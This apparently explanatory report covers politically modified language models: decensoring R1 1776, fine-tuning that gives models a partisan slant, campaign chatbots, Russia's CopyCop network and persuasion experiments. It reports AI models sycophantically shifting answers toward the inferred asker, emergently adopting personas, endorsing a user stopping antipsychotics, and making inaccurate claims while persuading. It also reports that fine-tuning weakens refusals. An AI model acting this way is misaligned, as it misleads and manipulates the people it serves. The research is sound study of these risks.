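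Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged whether each answer was evasive or sanitised. R1 1776's answers rarely were, unlike the original R1's, and it scored about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning. One of Perplexity's examples was a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 recited Beijing's position on Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed supply chains and investors.

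This is decent evidence that a modifier can remove a model's inherited evasiveness without badly damaging the model, but weaker evidence for Perplexity's larger promise of "unbiased" answers. Perplexity chose the topics, wrote the test and judged the outcome, and the Chinese government censors every topic it chose. A model could pass the test and still be evasive about American politics, or have picked up a new slant from whoever wrote the answers it was trained on. Perplexity released the weights but not the 40,000 training examples, so outsiders can't check what the model was taught to say instead.

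In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) describe a program they built to find subjects a model refuses to discuss, partly by writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. They tested the smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 and found few refusals in line with the Chinese government's position at full precision, but these refusals came back when they quantised the model.

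Perplexity's retraining had apparently hidden some of the old behaviour without erasing it, and a step most people regard as mere compression brought it out. Meta trained the smaller model as Llama 3.3, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on answers from R1, and Perplexity retrained it to undo part of what DeepSeek had done. Anyone who then shrinks it to fit a cheaper machine may unintentionally change its politics again.

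## Can a small dataset give a model a chosen slant, and what else changes with it?

Several research groups have shown since 2024 that training on a few thousand partisan examples can push a small open-weight model to the left or the right. Later work found that 50 to 200 examples about economics, music or office policy, with no party politics in them, can also shift a model's answers on crime, race and the environment. Someone who trains a model on such examples may unintentionally change its political opinions.

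### Training a partisan on purpose

In 2024 Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, in *PoliTune*, published a recipe that later researchers have reused. They collected posts from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then turned the posts into training data:

1. It discarded posts that were poor in quality or didn't fit the intended ideology.
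2. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction that the post could plausibly answer.
3. It wrote two fresh answers to the same instruction, one from the intended side and one from the opposite side.

This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for supervised fine-tuning, plus 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs for preference training. One pair responds to a question about how to make sure a source is credible. The chosen answer recommends the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one recommends the New York Times and the BBC.

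Agiza and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on this data with LoRA, using a single graphics chip. At intervals they asked the models about subjects such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 (far left) to 20 (far right). They also gave the models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions to agree or disagree with. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The models moved in the intended direction on both measures. The researchers published the shifts only as graphs, so exact figures are hard to give. Training on the posts alone, without instructions, worked less well.

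Training on the social media posts also made the models' writing sloppy. One Mistral model trained to lean left described itself as a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it". Training on the preference pairs produced more orderly prose, because a capable model had written both responses in each pair. Agiza and colleagues did not test whether the training had made the models less truthful or less capable.

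Other researchers have tried to give models more specific positions than left or right. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, adapted a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to the speeches of particular European parties. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, aimed for five American positions, from progressive left to conservative right. They sorted 447 politicians into five groups by which bills they sponsored together, then had GPT-4o turn the politicians' public statements into questions and answers. The dataset for each position had between 2,093 and 6,843 of these, plus other exercises such as ranking statements and filling gaps in party manifestos. They then trained Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have between 2.7 and 8 billion weights, on this data.

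The broad political positions were clearly distinct. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, instructing the models to take a position separated the progressives from the centrists by 2.44 points, while fine-tuning separated them by 7.38. Neighbouring positions were much harder to separate, and the gap of about one point between the progressive and ordinary left-wing versions could easily be due to chance.

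Paschalides and colleagues also asked the models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 real bills, and compared the answers with the records of members of Congress. On this test, fine-tuning sometimes made the models worse at matching the intended slant. When only told to be progressive, Llama 3 fell within the normal range for progressive members, but after fine-tuning it came out to the right of all of them. A model can apparently learn to talk like a progressive without making the same decisions as one.

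### Losses in logic and truthfulness

Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, examined what else the PoliTune data changes in a model. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on it and gave the models multiple-choice questions about formal logic and logical fallacies. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Unmodified | Left-trained | Right-trained |
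|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.6% | 45.0% | 26.6% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the right-trained Mistral had lost nearly all its measurable skill at this test. But Llama lost ten points when trained to the left and almost nothing when trained to the right, so neither ideology was consistently more damaging.

Korver and colleagues also asked 259 questions on which many people hold false beliefs, such as where Barack Obama was born. Fine-tuned models tended to lose more accuracy than models that were only prompted to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. Right-trained models lost the most, and the right-trained Mistral again did worst, but left-trained models improved on the politically sensitive questions. A program marked each answer by checking whether its wording was closer to a list of acceptable answers or a list of bad ones, so a change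 of style could have lowered some scores.

The researchers mostly blame the data, because nobody had checked the social media posts for accuracy. That seems plausible, but they had only one source for each side, so they can't separate the effect of right-wing opinions from that of Truth Social's writing.

Fine-tuning did have one advantage over prompting, which seems to make a model play a caricature of a partisan. The researchers had models complete sentences about ordinary Americans, labelled either liberal or conservative, and scored the descriptions from −10 to 10. A Llama given a short instruction to be left-wing described the liberals more favourably than the conservatives by 1.62 points. The left-trained Llama favoured them by only 0.50, the same as the unmodified model.

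### How do researchers measure political lean?

The studies of deliberate slant rely heavily on questionnaires and AI judges, and both have known weaknesses.

A questionnaire forces a model to make a choice it might not make in conversation. Korver and colleagues found that many unmodified models answer open political questions by stating that they have no opinion, but lean left when they must pick an option. For someone chatting with the model, the open answer matters more. The forced answer may still reveal something about how the model would slant a summary or a policy memo, but this can't be assumed.

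The Political Compass may also measure something other than what its axes are labelled, even when its results are consistent. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 26 models on it and two other questionnaires. Differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in scores, so the results were far from random. But Compass scores correlated at −0.64 with cultural progressivism as the other questionnaires measured it.

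Some researchers therefore look at what models write. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) gave 28 models writing tasks that draw out a position indirectly, and mapped the range of views each model would express, stay neutral on or reject. DeepSeek's models had the narrowest range and Google's Gemini models the widest. An average score would hide these differences. It would also fail to show that someone had narrowed what a model will discuss, if the change left the average the same. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, combined questionnaires with three analyses of written text, including a comparison with the language of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. All four methods found a slant in the same direction. Questionnaires are probably good enough to show the direction of a model's slant, but not its size.

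Scores also change with details that ought not to matter, such as the language of the test. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten possible pairs, the more left-wing model in English was the more right-wing one in another language, though some of these pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

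Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default. When the question seemed to come from a conservative Republican, their answers moved right eight times as much as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. One explanation is that the models already answer a typical questioner as if that person were progressive. Another is that a model near the left end of a scale has little room to move further left.

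It is sensible to vary language, phrasing, answer format and quantisation when testing a model, so that researchers can estimate how much of a score is noise. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a design that samples 300 combinations of these for each model.

AI judges are convenient because no one could read tens of thousands of answers. Korver and colleagues checked theirs against 50 American raters, half Democrats and half Republicans. The judges' scores correlated with the raters' at 0.47 for anger and 0.51 for toxicity, which is only moderate agreement. This check did not cover the judges' left–right scores. Those correlated at 0.95 or more with the Political Compass, but the comparison included models that the researchers had deliberately pushed apart, and even a crude measure would probably agree with the Compass about those. Wachter and colleagues avoid human judgement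 of the answers by using item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that accounts for how difficult each question is.

These flaws matter most when someone compares different models. Giving one model the same test before and after training cancels out many of them, though not all.

### Politics from economics lessons

Graham and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison with data that contained no overt politics. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had a model answer each one in three ways. The right-leaning answers stressed incentives and the costs of intervention, the left-leaning ones stressed market failures and inequality, and the balanced ones followed a textbook. All were in dry academic prose, and the instructions for writing them ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The researchers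 checked that every answer was factually defensible.

They also built similar datasets. One had 100 questions about musical taste, with answers that favoured country music in one version and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. Fifty answers gave workplace advice in the voice of an HR consultant who sees problems as systemic. Another fifty promoted dietary supplements, using only claims with some research behind them.

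For their main runs, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service. Every dataset passed the company's screening for harmful content.

The researchers asked each model open questions on ten subjects far from economics, including criminal justice, health and the environment. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Econ-Right, the model trained on right-leaning economics, moved right on all ten subjects, by 0.13 to 0.32. Econ-Left moved left on all ten, by 0.15 to 0.23. The model trained on HR advice shifted about 90% as far as Econ-Left, with a quarter as many examples. Answers to questions about jigsaws and similar hobbies barely changed, so the training hadn't just altered preferences in general.

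Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts inviting extreme right-wing views, such as race science, and 85 inviting extreme left-wing ones, such as support for revolutionary violence. A response scores 0 if it has no extreme content and 1 if it is fully extreme.

| Training data | Examples | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Right | 200 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
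| Econ-Left | 200 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Econ-Balanced | 200 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Music-Right | 100 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| HR advice | 50 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Supplement marketing | 50 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Many of the prompts were leading. Econ-Left argued that redistribution usually needs at least a credible threat of violence, but it had been asked for the best case for violent revolution. Econ-Right's answers to neutral questions are more worrying. When asked what it thought about Black people, it attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than to continuing discrimination.

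Other changes had little to do with left-right politics. On 40 prompts in which users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, the baseline scored 0.74 for pushing back. The model trained on supplement marketing scored 0.59, and one trained on 62 pieces of market-oriented business advice scored 0.51. The supplement model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking antipsychotics.

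Fine-tuning left the models' ability almost unchanged. GPT-4.1 solved 94.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, and nearly every fine-tuned version stayed within one percentage point of that. The exception was a model trained on deliberately false advice about food safety, which lost 16.2 points. Giving a model a slant therefore doesn't inevitably cause the damage that Korver and colleagues found in Mistral. That damage may have more to do with noisy data and a small model. Without a drop in test scores as a warning, the slant is harder to notice.

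The result holds up under several other measures. When three other models served as judges, the shifts they measured correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original judge's. On 1,506 questions from American opinion polls, which need no judge, the baseline model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 points. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics widened it to 0.072. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on explanatory pages from real think tanks, and the models again moved in the expected directions. But much of that material was openly political, so it is weaker evidence that the slant spreads to unrelated subjects.

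A model could shift rightward and still be left-wing. GPT-4.1 started at −8.38 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, and the Econ-Right version ended at −4.00, which is still well to the left. Only some versions crossed to the right, including Music-Right, which was trained on a taste for country music and landed in the right-authoritarian quarter. Its answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire were closest to those of the AfD, the furthest-right party in the Bundestag, while Econ-Right's were still closest to those of the Greens.

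Training on economics also had the unexpected side effect of making the model much more inclined to pick whichever option came first in forced choices. The baseline chose the left-leaning option 78% of the time when it came first and 61% when it came second. For Econ-Right, the figures were 62% and 23%. Testing only with the right-leaning option first would have shown a shift of 38 percentage points, whereas averaging over both orders gave 27.

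### Where the effect was weak

Much of the leftward shift may not require fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the unmodified model's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on every topic. Left-leaning examples moved the model left by 0.13 to 0.19 on the ten unrelated subjects, most of the way to the fine-tuned result. With right-leaning examples, the prompted model came close to Econ-Right on economics but barely moved on the unrelated subjects, where fine-tuning had a much larger effect.

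The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, the one open-weight model they tried. When they trained it on the same files with LoRA, Econ-Right moved it right by 0.039 and Econ-Left moved it left by 0.087. The balanced answers moved it right by 0.060, further than the right-leaning ones did. Similarly, the balanced version of GPT-4.1 scored −3.50 on the Political Compass, slightly to the right of the Econ-Right version. Perhaps both models start well to the left of an economics textbook, so any textbook answer pulls them right. But this doesn't explain why balanced answers would pull harder than right-leaning ones, and Graham and colleagues leave the cause open. At least part of the apparent right-wing slant may come from economics as a subject.

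Style also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in an ordinary chatbot's tone but kept every argument, the shifts were generally smaller. A second music dataset, which contrasted a snobbish classical connoisseur with an open-minded pop fan, gave mixed results, and the connoisseur came out further left on the environment.

Adding neutral data reduced the shift in both economics models, but much more in one than in the other. Graham and colleagues retrained the models on the 200 economics questions and answers plus 200 general ones, such as coding requests. Econ-Right's average shift fell from about 0.20 to 0.02, and only two of the ten subjects still showed a significant change. Econ-Left's fell from about 0.20 to 0.10, and all ten subjects remained significantly shifted. The researchers suggest that dilution weakened the right-leaning data more because that data went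 against GPT-4.1's existing lean. Someone who adds harmless examples as a precaution might therefore remove almost all of one slant but only half of another.

### What kind of person would give this answer?

The leading explanation is that the model infers what kind of speaker would give the answers in its fine-tuning data, and then answers as that speaker on everything else. Its pretraining data contained a lot of text by people whose views on tax were correlated with their views on crime, schools and the environment. Fine-tuning rewards the model for sounding like someone who opposes taxes on capital. It could learn 200 separate facts about how to discuss economics, but becoming slightly more like that person improves its score on all 200 examples at once.

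The idea grew out of research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Other groups got similar results by training models on bad medical advice. According to Graham and colleagues' survey, researchers have found features inside the models that correspond to personas and help cause the effect. Another group found that models learn a broad change of character more easily than a narrow change of behaviour. Betley and colleagues also showed that the training data needn't be harmful, since even training on outdated names for birds could give a model an unexpected identity.

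Several details in the economics and music experiments fit this account. The classical connoisseur's opinions aren't neatly left or right, but they sound like those of one particular professor. The model trained on false food-safety advice endorsed almost any claim that challenged the mainstream, whichever side it came from. Both models seem to have taken on a character more than a political position.

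Almost any fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, so another possible explanation for the extreme answers is that the model has become less likely to refuse. This would explain why right-leaning economics raised the score on left-wing prompts even more than on right-wing ones, and why balanced economics raised both. It can't explain all the results, though. A general weakening of safety training should have raised both scores, but the HR advice tripled the score on left-wing prompts while the score on right-wing prompts fell slightly below the baseline.

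The change may instead happen at a lower level than character. A neural network represents more concepts than it can store separately, so they overlap, and strengthening one can strengthen others that overlap with it. Other researchers have found neurons that respond to politics in general and link one topic to another. Either mechanism could spread a slant without any imagined speaker. Some of the spread probably comes from simple associations between words. Econ-Right became more likely to choose "right" over "left" for physical directions, and "starboard" over "port", but not "east" over "west".

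These accounts are compatible. A persona might be a convenient description of many overlapping concepts that change together. Graham and colleagues say the cause is still unknown, and they tested only supervised fine-tuning on models that don't reason before answering.

Whatever the mechanism, people who modify a model may give it dispositions they neither chose nor tested for. A company that trains an HR assistant on fifty consultant-style answers has chosen a tone and an approach to workplace disputes. It would probably test the assistant on more HR questions and perhaps run a standard ability test, and the assistant would do well on both. The company wouldn't think to ask about socialist governments or street protests, though the assistant's answers on those topics have also changed.

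Putting a few examples in a prompt before training on them is an easy way to preview the effects, but it would have missed most of the changes caused by training on right-leaning economics. Comparing the model's answers to a wide range of questions before and after training is more reliable, and Graham and colleagues have published their questions for others to use. This comparison can only find changes on subjects the questions cover.

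## How do campaigns and covert influence operations use such models, and do they persuade?

Chatbots exchanged text messages with tens of thousands of American voters before the midterm elections of November 2026, but news reports don't establish that any campaign had fine-tuned the model behind its chatbot. The best-documented political user of a modified open-weight model is CopyCop, a covert Russian network that runs hundreds of fake news sites. In experiments, a conversation with a model changes people's stated opinions more than a campaign advertisement does. But most people ignore political texts, and a field trial of covert AI persuasion found little effect.

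### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, to help elect the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. One message, quoted in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), invited questions about Taylor's record and described the sender as "a virtual assistant". Over 10,000 people replied, or about 1%. Taylor won easily, but nobody has published a comparison with similar voters who received no texts, so we can't tell whether the chatbot helped.

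Convos, the company that built the chatbot, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had roughly 50 by July 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. A client gives Convos material such as the candidate's biography, policies and events. With most such services, a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

Vector Political, a competitor, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It also said that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures seem inconsistent, since 5% of 2.5 million would be 125,000 replies. Perhaps the company sends several texts to each person, or doesn't count a reply of "stop" as a conversation. Either way, only a small minority talk to the chatbot at length, though Vector Political says a few have done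 so for hours.

Some candidates use the technology reluctantly. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't support. His campaign texted voters with AI chatbots anyway, because it wanted people to feel listened to. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about. Many campaigns may value that record as much as any persuasion.

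Other candidates put chatbots on their websites. Colin Allred, a Democrat running for a House seat in Texas, launched one in February 2026 and named it Marley after his dog. In *Meet Marley* (2026), Allred wrote that it would answer questions about his record in any language and tell people where and how to vote. In April, Clark Dean, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, launched the "Dean Machine", an AI persona that answers questions about his policies. According to BriefGlance's *Georgia's 'Dean Machine'* (2026), his campaign also studies the questions to learn what voters worry about. Both candidates openly presented these tools as AI.

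Government Technology reported that Kloiber, a congressional candidate, and a friend built an AI app from a large collection of the candidate's writing and speech. Kloiber used it to write to tens of thousands of Democratic voters. The letters carried Kloiber's signature and were tailored to each voter's work, neighbourhood and voting history.

AI agents may soon call voters and try to win them over, according to a Republican operative cited in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Republicans have generally adopted AI faster than Democrats. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for the left, reports that figures the American Association of Political Consultants' AI committee shared at a June meeting put Republicans about 20 percentage points ahead.

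### Were these models fine-tuned?

Campaigns and journalists usually say that a chatbot was "trained" on the candidate's material. This could mean fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. It could also mean that someone pasted the material into a system prompt or set up document lookup, neither of which changes the weights. With document lookup, a program searches the campaign's files for passages related to the voter's question and gives them to the model with the question.

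Reports on Convos leave it unclear how the company's chatbots are built. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes its models as "trained entirely" on material such as a candidate's website and past remarks. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the Wisconsin chatbot relied solely on data from Defend Our Courts. These sources can't account for all of a model's training, because even a fairly small model learns to write from trillions of tokens, far more text than any candidate's website contains. The chatbots must therefore run on a general-purpose model, but none of the reports names it. *Using AI-Powered Text Messaging Platform to Scale Interactive Voter Engagement*, an interview with Carroll on the podcast Digital Politics with Karen Jagoda, mentions an "AI knowledge base", which sounds more like document lookup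 than fine-tuning.

The reporting is no clearer about the others. CBS News describes texting agents as "loaded with campaign-approved material" and given instructions, which suggests prompting or lookup, but it doesn't identify Parsi's model. The reports on Vector Political, Marley, the Dean Machine and Kloiber's app specify neither the method nor the base model. Some of them may run on open-weight models, but voters have no way to find out.

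An earlier case shows how loosely people use the word "trained". In 2024 a candidate in Virginia built a chatbot to stand in for his opponent, Don Beyer, in a debate. KSL's *Virginia congressional candidate creates AI chatbot as debate stand-in for incumbent* says the chatbot used an OpenAI model accessed over the internet and describes it as "being trained" on Beyer's websites and press releases, but doesn't make clear whether the model's weights were changed.

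Even a product marketed as partisan may work through prompts. Change Agent's *The AI Platform for Social Impact & Political Advocacy* states that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all ban political use, and advertises a "progressive language model". But it offers to match a customer's style and substance through "in-context learning", in which the model reads the customer's uploaded documents as part of its prompt.

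Campaigns have good reasons to give a model a document rather than retrain it. A candidate's positions and events change every week, and a document is much easier to replace. Staff can also check it. The major companies' models usually help with this work, too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told four commercial models to argue for a position on immigration or the minimum wage, and the models complied in every conversation. A mainstream campaign doesn't need to download a model and remove its refusals to get that kind of help.

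### Who tells voters that they are texting a machine?

Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text but doesn't require it, judging by co-founder Andrew Missey's comments in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. California and North Dakota do require disclosure. Missey said that, anecdotally, some people write more when they know they are talking to an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), by contrast, reports a penalty for using AI as well as one for trying to persuade, based on responses from people in the US and Britain who were asked to imagine a human campaigner or a campaign chatbot trying to change their mind.

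The companies' clients often want to stay anonymous. Vector Political told NPR that this is partly to protect campaign secrets and partly because nobody knows how the public will react. A voter who knows the sender is a machine may still not know who is behind it. In *My First Encounter With a Political Spambot*, the software engineer Bedor describes an unsolicited text in which a bot called Emma tried to start a conversation about Israel. The bot gave its organisation as "Friends for Peace", but linked to a website belonging to an organisation called Allyvia.

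### How CopyCop uses a self-hosted model

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, hides its use of AI and who runs it. Its sites pose as local newspapers, fact-checkers and political parties, and publish stories meant to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Recorded Future, a security company that tracks the network, counted at least 200 new sites between January and September 2025 (*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, 2025). A further 94 had targeted Germany's February election, bringing the total for the year to over 300 by September.

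Recorded Future considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, operates the sites. It thinks he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The company grades its confidence, and some of its claims about the AI are more solid than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
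| CopyCop publishes articles that a language model rewrote | Remarks by the model left in published articles | Observed directly |
| The operators run the model on their own servers | A login page for self-hosted chat software on a site tied to Dougan, a script visible in his television interview, and his own statements | Strong inference |
| The model is an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 derivative that refuses less than the original | Dougan's mention of such a model, and an approximate match with a date in one article | Weaker inference |
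| The GRU helped to pay for the servers | Reporting by the Washington Post and statements by the US Treasury | Reported by others |
| The operators fine-tuned a model on Russian state news | Dougan's statement that he had asked for the articles | Intention only |

The last row concerns a round table in Moscow in January 2025, where Dougan complained that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news and said that models should be trained "from the Russian perspective". He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune models "originally trained in the West". The plan was realistic, since earlier experiments gave models of this size a political slant with a few thousand examples. But Recorded Future doesn't report whether TASS agreed or whether Dougan ever trained such a model. The derivative that CopyCop probably uses was already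 publicly available to download, and a prompt could be enough to make it rewrite news with a pro-Russian slant.

### What the leftover text gave away

In June 2025 two of CopyCop's sites ran an "exclusive" about planned Russian strikes on Ukrainian cities. On one site, the article ended with a remark that the rewrite was meant to be "a clear and concise summary". The model had evidently been told to rewrite someone else's article and had added a comment on its own work.

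A February article on a site that posed as an American newspaper also contained leftover text from the model acknowledging a request to format its answer as JSON, a layout that other programs can read. This suggests that a script was sending articles to the model and passing the results to the website, probably without anyone reading them. The same text gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

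Recorded Future used that date to narrow down the model. Dougan had mentioned a version of Llama altered to refuse less, and the company gives March 2023 as the cutoff of the closest match. It then chose the two most popular derivatives that fitted. This evidence isn't very strong, because the cutoff dates models output are often wrong, as the company acknowledges, and an operator may not choose the most popular derivative. The report also switches between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 when describing the parent model.

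Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why CopyCop had so much trouble with JSON. That's plausible, but unmodified small models make these mistakes too, and careless automation would cause trouble even with a better model.

*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses similar clues more systematically. It examines a collection of articles from an AI-driven influence campaign and finds leaked prompts and heavily repeated text. After comparing seven models, it concludes that the campaign most likely used the Llama 3 family, but it could not identify the particular derivative or how that derivative had been modified.

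### Why nobody at Meta could see it

If CopyCop had used ChatGPT, OpenAI could have seen thousands of requests to rewrite news articles with a pro-Russian slant. It could have connected the accounts, closed them and described the operation publicly. AI companies do this regularly. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how readily models help to spread real Russian, Chinese and Iranian state claims, cites reports by Google, Anthropic and Microsoft on state-backed misuse of their own models.

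When someone runs Llama on a private server, Meta receives no record of its use and has no account to close. Investigators have to work from the published articles, the websites' registration details and whatever the operators reveal. CopyCop's operators revealed a great deal, since Dougan discussed his plans in public and showed part of his code on television. A more discreet operator would be much harder to catch, so the known cases probably make outsiders seem better at detecting these operations than they are.

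The model also plays a smaller part in the operation than one might expect from the number of sites. Of the 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted mentions on social media by the time of the report. The other 29 had published only rewritten news. Those articles make an invented newspaper look as if it has a staff, so the operators can later use it to publish a forged document or an interview with a fake whistleblower. Recorded Future thinks people in Moscow prepare most of these forgeries and fake interviews, and that friendly influencers then spread them.

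The company calls CopyCop's impact significant because such stories often get a lot of attention on social media. But attention doesn't show that people believed the stories, and in this case most of it went to deepfakes and forgeries. CopyCop is good evidence that a self-hosted model makes it cheap to run hundreds of fake newspapers, but almost no evidence of whether the model's text changes anyone's mind.

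### Measuring persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments on that question, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to move them towards one side, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. An effect of 9 points means the average final rating was 9 points closer to the model's side than the control group's.

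They tested many ways of making a model more persuasive. The table gives the extra attitude change from each, in points.

| Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | +2.94 to +3.60 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o instead of the older version | +3.50 |
| A reward model that chooses the replies, with open-weight models | +2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.63 |
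| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | +2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | +1.59 |
| Information about the listener | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive dialogues | +0.26, not significant |

Personalisation mattered very little, despite years of worry about it. The researchers put participants' views in the prompt, fine-tuned on personal data and trained a personalised reward model, but none of these increased persuasion by more than one point.

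Fine-tuning on successful conversations barely helped either, which is surprising given how easily a few hundred examples can change a model's opinions. Much of what a successful conversation contains, such as its topic and the listener's mood, didn't cause its success. A model that imitates the conversation may learn a persuader's manner without learning which sentence changed the listener's mind.

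The reward model deals with this more directly, by scoring the 12 replies that the chat model drafts at each turn. The listener sees only the winner:

reply sent = the candidate r with the highest R(conversation so far, r)

where R is the predicted change in the listener's opinion. If the predictions for the candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of 12 is on average about 1.63s above the mean. With 20 candidates it would be 1.87s. The number of candidates therefore matters less than how much they differ, and this may be why the method did less for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training makes those models' replies more alike, which leaves the reward model little to choose between.

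Choosing among replies in this way raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest Llama in the study used about fifty times as much computing power in pretraining. The researchers estimate that, for models with identical post-training, that much extra computing would add about 3 points, which is about what the small model gained from choosing among replies.

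### What persuasion does to accuracy

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

However, only 81% of the claims counted as accurate. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open-weight models by 2.22 percentage points. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information lowered its accuracy much more, from 78% under other instructions to 62%. The researchers estimate that conversations under the most persuasive combination of conditions would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of the claims in them would be inaccurate.

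The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make up information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce twenty relevant facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones. Fine-tuning on the persuasive dialogues made the models' claims 4.89 points more accurate but had no significant effect on persuasion.

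A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect on their attitudes remained. The researchers didn't run this follow-up for the small Llama with its reward model.

### Why the small model isn't as cheap as it looks

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive models and avoid the big companies' safeguards. Their result points that way, but the eight-billion-weight model relied on a reward model built from GPT-4o. The researchers had fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with real people, worth roughly $100,000 by the earlier estimate.

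The method also takes a lot of computation. In a seven-turn conversation, the small model writes at least 84 replies and the far larger one scores them all, but the listener reads only seven. Because the scoring happened on OpenAI's service, the company could in principle see every conversation, so a covert operator who copied the set-up exactly would lose the main advantage of self-hosting. New users can't copy it exactly anyway, because OpenAI no longer offers them fine-tuning.

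The modifier could instead train an open-weight model to do the scoring. This might work well, but the experiments didn't test it. The modifier would still need conversations with people whose opinions were measured before and after, and data from British adults discussing British politics might not be much use in another country.

The gain may also be larger than the experiments show, because all 12 candidate replies followed the same instructions about which strategy to use. Hackenburg and colleagues think the reward model would do better if it could also choose between strategies.

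### Are chatbots better than campaign advertisements?

Chen and colleagues compared newer models with the kind of advertising that campaigns already use. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific, the survey site Hackenburg and colleagues had used. Some watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Others discussed the issue with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. A control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page.

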